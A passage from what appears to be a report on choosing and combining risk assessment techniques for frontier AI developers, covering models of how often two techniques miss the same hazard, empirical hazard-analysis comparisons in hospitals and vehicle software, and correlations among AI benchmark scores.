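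Delphi and the nominal group technique are harder to separate. IEC puts both in its group of techniques for eliciting views, and both begin with people answering independently. But in the nominal group technique an open discussion follows, and only the final vote is anonymous. A junior member of the abuse team may not want to explain in front of a manager that reports go unread for days. Delphi keeps that person's answers anonymous throughout but can take months, while a nominal group can finish in one meeting. If the developer asks the same people the same question, the techniques are near-duplicates, and it should choose based on how much time it has and whether people feel free to speak. If it brings in hospital technicians for one of them, it will learn more, but mainly because it has asked different people.

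A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from events to the events they influence, and a probability for each event given its direct causes. Experts in a cross-impact analysis also estimate conditional probabilities, so for two events the techniques can use the same numbers. They differ when there are three or more events. For example, a wave of attacks on hospitals might depend on a rival's downloadable model and on a criminal group that sells such attacks. In a cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the chance of a wave given the model and, separately, given the group, but these estimates don't determine the chance given both. For a Bayesian network, experts estimate the chance for each of the four combinations of the model and the group being present or absent.

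The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so an analyst who wants to show that attacks lead to news reports, which lead to more attacks, has to split the diagram into time steps. Koessler and Schuett prefer cross-impact analysis because it can take more complex interactions into account. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong claim, and people can make it without noticing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, drew a network with only six variables and found that accepting it meant accepting 26 elementary statements about which variables are irrelevant to which. In a cross-impact analysis, the experts have to consider every pair of variables.

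Bayesian networks and cross-impact analysis both miss any event that is not on the list, and the experts' errors affect the results of both. A developer with one panel of experts and one list of events therefore has little reason to use both. It could choose a Bayesian network if combinations of causes matter most, or cross-impact analysis if it suspects feedback between events or is unsure which events are connected.

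Bow tie analysis and STPA both deal with safeguards, but they miss quite different problems. In the hospital case, the bow tie showed that nobody had tested the hospital's backups. The STPA would probably have missed this, because the hospital lay outside the system under analysis. But the STPA showed that the abuse team and the access team had each come to rely on the other. A bow tie would show the two teams' work as separate safeguards, both apparently working. A developer that has the resources for both techniques should therefore not treat them as near-duplicates.

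### What a representative can leave out

The structured what-if technique is the clearest loss when a developer keeps only one technique from each group of near-duplicates. It and the fishbone method both use structured brainstorming, but a team needs an unwanted event before it can draw a fishbone diagram, and the what-if prompts help the team think of such events. A developer with only the fishbone method would need another source of events. Koessler and Schuett's shortlist does include scenario analysis and taxonomies, which can supply them.

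The loss from dropping frequency-number diagrams is less obvious. Koessler and Schuett call them a special case of a risk matrix, limited to deaths, and consider matrices more comprehensive. A matrix does cover more kinds of harm, but a frequency-number diagram adds up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least a given number of people. In the earlier example, a team split one risk into ten methods of attack, each too unlikely to require action in the matrix. If each method has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing at least 100 people, the diagram would show one such disaster about every ten years.

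ALARP also has a different purpose from a matrix. A team can use a matrix to find that the risk of attacks by vetted customers has medium priority, then use ALARP to decide whether checking whole conversations, and not only single requests, would be a reasonable further step.

The rule is still reasonable for a short introduction to more than a hundred techniques. A company that has never used any of them would gain little from learning three ways to diagram causes. The rule becomes risky when a developer treats the shortlist as complete, because the developer will then never look for risks that only the techniques excluded as "similar" would reveal.

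### How much a second technique finds

Littlewood and colleagues modeled how many software faults two techniques, such as testing a program and reading its code, find when used together. They note that the model is general enough for other uses. Here, hazards take the place of faults.

For each hazard *i*, let *a*(*i*) be the chance that one run of technique *A* misses it, and *b*(*i*) the chance that one run of *B* misses it. Some hazards are harder to find than others, so these numbers vary. The model assumes that, for any particular hazard, the two runs succeed or fail independently. The chance that both miss hazard *i* is then *a*(*i*) × *b*(*i*). Averaging this over all hazards gives

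*P*(both miss) = mean of *a* × mean of *b* + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The last term is the covariance of the two miss rates. It is positive if hazards that are harder for *A* to find also tend to be harder for *B*, and negative if they tend to be easier for *B*. Multiplying the two average miss rates, as many people would, is correct only when the covariance is zero.

Suppose half of the hazards are ordinary and half are unusual. *A* misses 10% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the unusual ones, or 30% on average. *B* misses 50% of the ordinary ones and 10% of the unusual ones, which is also 30% on average.

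| What the developer adds to one run of *A* | Ordinary hazards still missed | Unusual hazards still missed | All hazards still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the first result | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| A separate run of *A* by a new team | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| A technique that misses 30% of both kinds | 3% | 15% | 9% |
| One run of *B* | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who simply multiplied 0.3 by 0.3 would expect 9%. The covariance of *A* and *B* is −0.04, which lowers the figure to 5%. When the developer repeats *A*, the covariance becomes the variance of *A*'s miss rates, 0.04, which raises the figure from 9% to 13%. A variance cannot be negative, so repeating a technique never does better than the multiplication suggests. It does equally well only if every hazard is equally hard to find, which Littlewood and colleagues think is never true of a real procedure.

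*A* misses unusual hazards far more often than other hazards, so 83% of the hazards that the first run missed are unusual. This makes them a harder set for a second team using *A*, which will miss 43% of them, whereas the first team missed 30% of all hazards.

Repeating a technique with a new team is still worthwhile. The first run of *A* misses 30 of 100 hazards. A second run finds 17 of those, while *B* would find 25. But the benefit of each further run shrinks quickly. Three runs of *A* miss 6.3% of the hazards, compared with 5% for one run each of *A* and *B*. Four runs of *A* miss 3.1%, compared with 0.25% for two runs of each technique. The new team also needs to work separately, because if it starts from the first team's notes, its results will be closer to an exact copy.

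### Measuring how alike two techniques are

Littlewood and colleagues also propose a measure of diversity, the average squared difference between two techniques' miss rates. For *A* and *B* this is 0.4² = 0.16, because the rates differ by 40 percentage points for both kinds of hazard. Expanding the square gives a useful formula, in which "*AA*" means the share of hazards that two runs of *A* leave, and so on:

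*AB* = (*AA* + *BB*) / 2 − (average squared difference) / 2.

In the example, this is 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05. If two runs of *A* are as good as two runs of *B*, running each once is at least as good as running either one twice, and it gets better as the techniques become less alike. Littlewood and colleagues extend this to any number of techniques. If the techniques are equally good in a similar sense, it is best to use all of them and divide the effort as evenly as possible.

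Choosing a representative can also go wrong when one technique is similar to two others that differ more from each other. The technique in the table that misses 30% of both kinds of hazard, labeled *C* here, has miss rates that differ from *A*'s by 20 points and from *B*'s by 20 points. A reviewer using this measure might therefore find *C* similar to both and keep only *C*. But *A* and *B* differ from each other by 40 points, and they are the best pair. Together they miss 5% of the hazards, while two runs of *C*, or *C* with either of the others, miss 9%.

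Using two different techniques is not always better than repeating one. If *B* missed 90% of ordinary hazards and 40% of unusual ones, *A* and *B* together would miss 14.5% of hazards. Repeating *A* would miss slightly fewer, 13%, even though the covariance would still be negative. The condition of equal merit therefore matters, and merit should be compared for equal amounts of effort. If a developer can finish four fishbone diagrams in the time that one STPA takes, it should compare the STPA with all four.

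Severity can also change the answer. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a procedure may find small faults well but miss the ones that cause most failures, so they also weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. A developer could similarly weight hazards by expected harm. If the unusual hazards account for 90% of the harm, *A* and *B* together miss hazards that account for 5% of the total harm, but two runs of *B* miss only 3.4%. A developer that cares mostly about unusual disasters might therefore be right to repeat the technique that is best at finding them.

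### A test with planted faults

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling software. Other researchers had designed the experiment before the model existed, and had planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs. After excluding some participants, they had results from 27 computer science students who had checked the code and 36 who had tested what the program did. The share of students who missed each fault is an estimate of its miss rate.

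| Share of faults still missed | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, according to the model | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, multiplying the averages | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, the methods had strongly opposed blind spots. For example, 15% of the code checkers and 94% of the testers missed one particular fault. Combining the methods therefore worked better than multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, meaning the methods tended slightly to miss the same faults, but using both still worked better than repeating either. Two techniques can therefore be worth combining even if their blind spots are not opposite.

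The experiment's data also produced an exception, in which testing twice does slightly better than using each method once. The researchers had divided the faults into two classes, according to whether the code dealt with sections of a train's route. Littlewood and colleagues used the average miss rate for each class to predict the results for a new program with equal numbers of both. Testing twice would leave 19.2% of the faults undetected, and using each method once would leave 19.4%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the better choice depends on which kinds of fault are present as well as on the methods.

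Students looking for planted faults are in a very different position from a team assessing AI risks. The researchers knew every fault in the programs, while a developer never has a complete list of its hazards. The estimates also rest on only 16 faults. The study is useful to a developer mainly because it shows what to record. A developer that records which technique found which hazard, and later learns of hazards that every technique missed, can begin to estimate these rates for broad classes of hazard. Finding out how much risk assessment techniques differ in practice requires studies that compare them directly.

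### Two arguments for one safety claim

Developers also combine techniques to become more confident in a single claim, such as "the output filter stops nearly all requests for help with intrusions". Safety engineers call an argument with several separate lines of support "multi-legged". Littlewood and Wright modelled one for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

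One leg of the argument consists of 4,602 tests without a failure. The testers identify failures using an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether each output is correct. The other leg is a formal verification that the program meets its specification. The oracle may miss failures, and the specification may describe the wrong behaviour. A single misunderstanding of what the system should do could cause both errors.

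In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a 12% probability that the claim is false. Using both legs lowers this to 4.5%, a large improvement but still about three times the 1.44% given by multiplying the two probabilities.

The improvement also depends on a favourable assumption. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively related in this example, but the probabilities they list make the relation negative. The specification is wrong with probability 0.35 and the oracle with probability 0.5, so both would be wrong with probability 0.175 if they were independent. The example has 0.10. Putting other values into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

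| Chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong | Doubt with both legs |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.175 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 |

Each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 or 0.13 in all three rows, so the second leg loses most of its benefit when the two assumptions tend to fail together.

In the hospital case, the developer might support its claim about the filter with a red-teaming exercise and a review of real conversations. If both use the same automated grader to decide whether an answer would have helped an attacker, the grader's mistakes could affect both results. A second grader, or a security expert who checks a sample by hand, might then add more confidence than a third exercise.

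Littlewood and Wright also found that favorable evidence can reduce confidence. In an extreme example, an expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. But if the expert learns of the successful verification after seeing the test results, confidence drops from 99.96% to 96.7%.

This can happen because the expert thinks the program is probably good but almost certainly not perfect. In the model, verification against a correct specification almost never succeeds unless the program is perfect, while verification against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful verification therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to nearly 4%. In this example, a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the expert also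 trusts the tests less.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example are probably unrealistic. They also made simplifying assumptions to keep the maths manageable, and they take no position on whether real experts would have this problem. In practice, if skilled red teamers attack a new filter 1,000 times and never get through, the filter may be excellent, or the grader may be failing to recognise harmful answers. A developer that expected at least a few successes should check the grader before reporting the result.

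*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument about cyber misuse in which several independent claims must all be true. If five such claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 77%. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might increase confidence. Littlewood and Wright's model supports this, provided that the arguments do not depend on the same doubtful assumption.

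### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers have argued about a general version of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences* lists John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap among those who found it plausible. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that the thesis can fail when people are unsure whether their instruments work. Under certain conditions, positive results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent ones.

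As a simplified example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its filter is strong enough. Each of its tests has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. An unreliable test gives a random answer and passes the filter 25% of the time. The filter then passes twice.

If both passes come from the same test, they are more probable under a strong filter than under a weak one by a factor of

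(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25²) / (0.8 × 0.25²) = 5.

If they come from two separate tests, the factor is

((0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25))² = 4.

The developer's confidence rises to 83% with the repeated test and to 80% with two different ones. An unreliable test would pass the filter twice only about 6% of the time, so two passes from the same test are also evidence that the test works. One pass from each of two different tests is weaker evidence that either works. The repeated test loses its advantage if the tests are more likely to be reliable to begin with. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, confidence rises to 94% with the repeated test and to 96% with two different ones.

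The result depends on unreliable tests giving random answers. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, argued that unreliable sources may instead be systematically biased, and showed that the thesis then holds when comparing fully independent sources with fully dependent ones. In the filter example, if an unreliable test always passes the filter, repeating the same test adds nothing. If each test has a 20% chance of being reliable, the developer's confidence is 56% after two passes from one test and 61% after passes from two different tests.

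Claveau also found that when sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's way of measuring partial independence is inconsistent. Philosophers still disagree, and much of the disagreement is about how to model an unreliable source. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, argue that changing this model changes how much weight consistent results deserve.

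A developer choosing techniques therefore needs to consider how each one is likely to go wrong. A user trial with few participants may give a misleading result by chance, and repeating it is a good way to find out. A capability test that allows the model too few attempts will understate its abilities every time, so repeating it will not reveal the problem. Detecting that kind of systematic error requires a technique that is not prone to the same error.

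The developer can also test the technique itself. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) compares repeated and varied measurements with calibration, which means checking an instrument against cases where the answer is already known. Much as the railway researchers planted faults, a developer could give a risk workshop the description of an old system whose failures the developer already knows, and count how many the team finds. If the team misses the same kind of failure each time, the developer knows that the next technique has to be good at finding that kind.

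## Whether different techniques find different hazards

Researchers can test whether one technique catches hazards that another misses by applying both to the same system and comparing the lists of hazards. They have done this in hospitals, on vehicle software and on an AI image generator. The lists usually overlap only partly, but the reason is harder to determine because in most of these studies different people applied each technique.

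### Two workshops at a London clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service where pharmacists set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients have a blood test every six to eight weeks. One group of five people used the structured what-if technique, and another five used a health-care version of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), asking how each step of the service could fail. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such techniques before. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

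Two of the researchers then judged which hazards appeared in both lists.

| | What-if group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 61 | 72 |
| Full match in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because one group's entry sometimes matches two of the other's. For example, the what-if group wrote that a patient might be unaware of an invitation, while the FMEA group had separate entries for invitations from the hospital and from the community clinic. In one partial match, the what-if group mentioned patients' transport needs, while the FMEA group mentioned special requirements in general.

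How much the groups agreed depended on the task. For the blood test itself, each group listed five hazards, and four of them matched fully. For scheduling appointments, the what-if group listed five hazards and the FMEA group listed 13, and none matched fully. A short, well-defined task probably has fewer hazards to find.

The groups also differed on serious hazards. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match in the what-if list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. The what-if group picked out three hazards as especially important. The FMEA group found two of them but did not rate them as high risk.

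### Estimating how many hazards both groups missed

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many hazards there were in total. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. Someone catches fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a third of a later catch carry marks, the earlier catch probably contained about a third of all the fish. For two lists of hazards, the estimate is

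total ≈ (hazards in one list × hazards in the other) / hazards in both.

Counting each partial match as half gives an overlap of about 22.75 and an estimated total of 61 × 72 / 22.75, or about 193 hazards. Potts and colleagues corrected for small samples and got 190. The two groups together had listed about 110 different hazards, so by this estimate they missed about 80.

This figure is very uncertain. The simple formula gives 266 if partial matches do not count and 151 if they count in full. The researchers added the category of partial matches after judging the lists separately and reaching only moderate agreement (0.48, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Potts and colleagues estimated that the FMEA group found 37% of the what-if group's hazards, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 49%. This uncertainty due to chance would alone give totals from about 147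 to 277.

The formula also assumes that a hazard on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other list. Suppose a system has 200 hazards, 100 ordinary and 100 unusual, and each of two groups finds 70. These invented cases show how the estimate can go wrong:

| What the groups find | Hazards that count as found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both find 60 ordinary hazards and 10 unusual ones | 37 | 132 |
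| The same, but the judges overlook 12 matches | 25 | 196 |
| One finds 60 ordinary and 10 unusual, the other 10 ordinary and 60 unusual | 12 | 408 |

In the top row, both groups tend to find the ordinary hazards and miss the same others, so their lists overlap heavily and the search looks more complete than it is. If there were another 100 hazards that neither group could find, the estimate would still be 132.

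In the middle row, the judges miss some matches because the groups worded the same hazard differently. This makes the measured overlap too small and the estimate larger. The estimate is close to the true figure here only because two errors cancel out.

In the bottom row, each technique tends to find the hazards the other misses, which is what a developer hopes for. This is negative covariance in Littlewood and colleagues' model. In this case, the formula gives twice the true total.

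A difference in scope can have the same effect. Suppose a developer has 40 hazards involving customer accounts, 40 involving the output filter and 40 involving theft of the model. One team covers accounts and the filter, another covers the filter and theft, and each finds half the hazards in its area. Each list then has 40 entries, but they can overlap only on the filter, where about 10 will match. The formula therefore estimates 160 hazards, although there are 120.

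### What neither group found

For the clinic, Potts and colleagues could compare the workshops' results with analyses of past incidents, staff interviews, observations and the minutes of the board that oversaw the service's safety. According to the incident analyses and observations, one of the main problems was communication with other services, especially patients' family doctors. Both lists largely omitted this problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples, and neither considered that the electronic record might differ from the paper record patients keep.

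The main reason seems to be that the diagram showed only tasks under the service's own control, so both groups spent the day looking for hazards in those tasks. Both techniques allow people to look beyond them. The figure of 190 is therefore at best an estimate of the hazards in the tasks shown.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares FMEA results with incident reports and finds a similar gap. One team at each of two hospitals in the same National Health Service trust had used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Staff had reported 22 relevant incidents over three years, and the teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of them. Of the nine they had missed, seven involved doses that patients never received and two involved drug charts that gave the wrong route for the medicine.

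Incident reports are incomplete too, since staff can only report what they notice. But omitted doses were the type of failure staff reported most often, and neither of the two teams listed them, even though the team members worked with these drugs. Both teams used FMEA, so the study cannot show whether another technique would have done better, but reading the incident reports beforehand would have alerted them to the problem.

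### When different teams use the same technique

Shebl and colleagues compared those two teams with each other in an earlier paper, from 2009. According to Potts and colleagues' summary, the teams mapped the process similarly, but only a few failures appeared on both lists, and the teams rated the severity of those failures differently. Two teams' lists can therefore have little overlap even when both teams use the same technique.

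The number of hazards found also varies. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, staff at two hospitals applied a version of FMEA to their intensive care units. One hospital listed 378 potential failures and judged 18 of them unacceptable. The other listed only 184 but judged 42 unacceptable. The units differed as well as the teams, so the choice of team may not explain all of the difference. Still, the results show that a longer list need not contain more of the failures that people consider serious.

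The small overlap at the London clinic could have three explanations. The what-if technique and FMEA may direct attention to different hazards. The two groups may have known or cared about different things, even though their professions matched. Or the results may be noisy, and the same people might have written a different list on another day. The overlap is even harder to interpret because the what-if workshop took two hours and the FMEA workshop took six, including lunch. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time.

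To separate these explanations, researchers would need several teams for each technique. Suppose four teams each list 60 hazards, two using FMEA and two using the what-if technique. On average, a pair of teams shares 20 hazards if they used different techniques and 25 if they used the same one. That leaves 40 unmatched hazards per list when the techniques differ, but 35 would have been unmatched anyway, so the change of technique accounts for only five. Without the same-technique comparison, researchers might attribute all 40 to the choice of technique. To tell differences between people from noise, they could ask a team to repeat its analysis some months later, though its members would remember part of their earlier list.

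Few published studies allow even a simple comparison between techniques. Of the 62 studies covered in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single technique and 12 used two.

### FMEA and STPA on a car's braking system

Supporters of STPA argue that it finds hazards that FMEA and fault trees miss, especially those involving software, people and interactions between components. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that the earlier comparisons came from people who had helped to develop STPA. They compared FMEA and STPA themselves on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond.

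One researcher had already applied STPA to the system and found 22 hazards. A colleague who had not seen those results applied FMEA to the same documents and found 21. According to the researchers' table, 11 of the STPA hazards corresponded to 13 of the FMEA hazards, which left 11 found only with STPA and eight found only with FMEA. Their diagram shows nine for STPA alone, probably because someone subtracted 13 instead of 11 from 22.

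About half of the hazards on each list therefore had a counterpart on the other, a little more than at the clinic. Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type and found no clear difference between the techniques. Two of the hazards found only with STPA concerned interactions between components, while none of those found only with FMEA did. This fits the claims for STPA, but the numbers are too small to support them. Even if the true share were two in 11 for both techniques, there would be a 20% chance that none of the eight hazards found only with FMEA concerned interactions.

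Some of the differences may also be due to who did the analysis. Only the FMEA list included an attacker who pretends to be one of the system's measuring devices. This could be because the analyst used a version of FMEA that allows for attackers, or because he had co-written a paper on security testing.

STPA did produce more detailed causes for hazards, including delays and lost signals, because its prompts cover problems such as a command arriving too late or not at all. A developer that already knows its main hazards might choose STPA for this reason, even if it adds few new ones.

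Neither analyst found a hazard that the researchers classified as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input. But the driver receives the warnings and can switch off the automatic braking by intervening, so both analysts may have overlooked hazards of this type. Both relied on the same descriptions of the system, taken from patents and published papers. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 38 hazards, of which the two lists contain about 31, but the estimate would not indicate that a whole type might be missing.

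Sulaman and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases, a technique that starts from how people use a system. Misuse cases were better at finding failures in how users interact with the system, and FMEA was better at finding failures in its inner workings. This difference follows from how the techniques work, so it is more likely to hold for other teams.

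### A controlled experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) dealt more carefully with differences between teams. Its 21 students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every technique once, on a different system each time.

| System | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
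| Anti-lock brakes | FMEA | Fault trees | STPA |
| Aircraft collision warning | Fault trees | STPA | FMEA |

A strong group or an easy system would therefore not favour any one technique. The students had to write safety requirements for the software, meaning things it must or must not do. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements, sorted them into types and recorded how long the work took. These are the averages:

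| Technique | Share of all requirements | Share of all types | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Students wrote the most requirements with STPA, and the differences between all three techniques were statistically significant. STPA also took the longest, so it produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA.

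The shares of requirements add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner pooled the three lists without removing duplicates. If so, 44% is the share of the pooled entries that came from students using STPA, not the share of all possible requirements that those students found. The three groups could have written many of the same requirements, or none.

The shares of types are a better measure of overlap. They add up to 173%, so each type that students found at all was found with an average of 1.7 of the three techniques. Students using STPA, the technique with the highest count, still missed 30% of the types. Some of those must have come from FMEA or fault trees, so STPA did not make the other two redundant.

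The experiment has other limits. Each technique has only three results, one from each group, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements without judging how much each would contribute to safety. The scheme for sorting them into types came partly from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and may therefore favour it. The design balances the groups on average, but on any single system a different group used each technique, so a count of shared requirements would still have mixed the effect of the technique with the effect of the people.

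### One analyst and a text-to-image product

If the same analyst applies both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), differences between teams can't explain different results. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Beyond the ML Model*, which studied a product that generates images from written descriptions. They interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who used them. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three colleagues commented on drafts.

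| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Rismani and colleagues did not count how many entries overlapped, so the equal totals don't show whether the techniques found the same hazards. The entries also differ in kind, since a failure mode concerns a single step and an unsafe control action concerns a decision or command.

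Their examples are more useful. Both analyses showed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. In the FMEA, Rismani and colleagues add that these may be words used in particular social groups, so the product might fail to recognize words that artists from those groups use. Only the STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. The STPA also showed that the product team might not see how the filter affects finished images, and so might set the wrong limits for the model.

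The same person led both analyses, so the technique probably explains this difference better than the analyst does. STPA requires a diagram of who controls what, so the analyst had to think about how the two teams work together. Her FMEA of the training data covered six filtering steps, none of which involved a conversation between teams. If she had added "agree the requirements" as a step, she might have found the delay with FMEA too. An FMEA's coverage therefore depends heavily on which steps the analyst lists.

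Using one analyst also has a drawback: ideas from one analysis can carry over to the other, making the techniques look more alike than they would if different analysts had applied them. Rismani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and compared the results with published research instead of a record of the product's actual failures.

### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

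Frontier developers should not use the percentages from these studies to predict how much the hazards found by different teams will overlap. A clinic has a fixed series of tasks and a braking system has a fixed set of parts, but customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Two teams might find fewer hazards in common because there are so many more to find, or they might find more in common because people who work on AI risk tend to read the same papers and start from the same short list of dangers. The studies don't show which effect is stronger.

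The influence of scope is more likely to carry over to AI, because it depends on how people search for hazards rather than on the system they are examining. At the clinic, the most serious problems arose when patients moved between organisations, and the diagram omitted those transfers. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests also lay between two organisations. In the hospital case, if the diagram showed only the developer's own accounts, filters and staff, every technique could miss the hospitals' software suppliers. An incomplete taxonomy could have the same effect. Developers might find more hazards by changing the diagram than by changing the technique.

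Differences between teams probably also occur in AI risk assessment, and may be larger there. A security researcher, a biologist and a lawyer assessing a new model have much less shared experience than pharmacists who have followed the same routine at one clinic for years. The AI assessors also have no long record of incidents to check their judgments against.

The evidence for any particular technique is weaker. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students wrote more requirements with STPA, but Sulaman and colleagues found almost equal numbers of hazards with STPA and FMEA. None of the studies weighted overlap by severity, so we cannot tell from them whether a second technique is good at finding the rare disasters that matter most for frontier AI. The studies support making more than one list of hazards, but they do not establish that the lists must come from different techniques. A developer with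 time for two workshops would do best to change both the people and the technique for the second one, since nobody has shown which change adds more.

Checking against incident records also takes little effort. Hospitals had these records before the workshops began, and the records revealed hazards that two teams or two techniques had both missed. Frontier developers now have some incident records of their own, including logs of misuse and the test failures of 2026, but they can't check their lists this way for harms that have never happened.

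## Near-duplicates among tests of AI models

Researchers studying risk workshops have only a few lists of hazards to compare. Tests of AI models produce far more data, because researchers can run the same tests on dozens of models. They can then check whether two tests rank the models alike. These comparisons matter to frontier developers, who rely heavily on such tests.

### Four kinds of test

Developers can use trials with human users, red teaming by people or programs, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings by reading or changing its numerical activity while it produces an answer.

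In the hospital case, these would give the developer different information:

| Kind of test | What the developer could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How many intrusion tasks the model completes | Skills outside the task set, and whether people can make use of the model's skill |
| Red teaming | Whether a determined tester can get help with an attack | Attacks the testers did not think of, and how often real customers would try them |
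| Trial with users | How much more people achieve with the model | Small effects, and what unusually skilled users could do |
| Study of internals | Whether the model registers that a request is harmful, or that it is in a test | Anything outside the model, and activity that nobody can yet interpret |

A developer can also turn red teaming into a benchmark by saving the attacks that worked and running them on each new model. This takes little work, but it can't uncover new ways past the safeguards because nobody is searching for them.

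### How much capability scores have in common

Most comparisons of benchmarks use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared scores on 15 benchmarks in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics therefore tends to be good at coding too, and a second mathematics test adds only slightly less information than a coding test would.

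Analysts can also use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) does this for 12 capability benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does it for five. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a related method on ten. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider collection of benchmarks from 2023 onwards.

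| Analysis | Benchmarks | Models | Variation that one dimension captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 12 | 26 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 156 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Wider collection | Those with at least eight scores | About half |

These percentages largely restate the correlations. If every pair among *b* benchmarks has a correlation of *r*, the first component captures

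(1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*) / *b*

of the variation. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 70%, almost exactly what they measured. A developer should therefore not treat the high correlations and the single large component as two separate findings.

Researchers disagree about what the rest of the variation contains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three separate abilities, and another study in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that the number of further factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. Epoch AI found a second component of borderline statistical significance, on which several of Anthropic's Claude models scored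 highest. These models did well at tasks that involve operating software, and less well at vision and advanced mathematics.

Why the common factor exists matters more to a developer than its exact size. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a model that improves at one improves at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in a contingent world, a developer that trains a model specifically to find software weaknesses could raise that skill without much change in the model's mathematics scores, and the developer could not predict this from past correlations.

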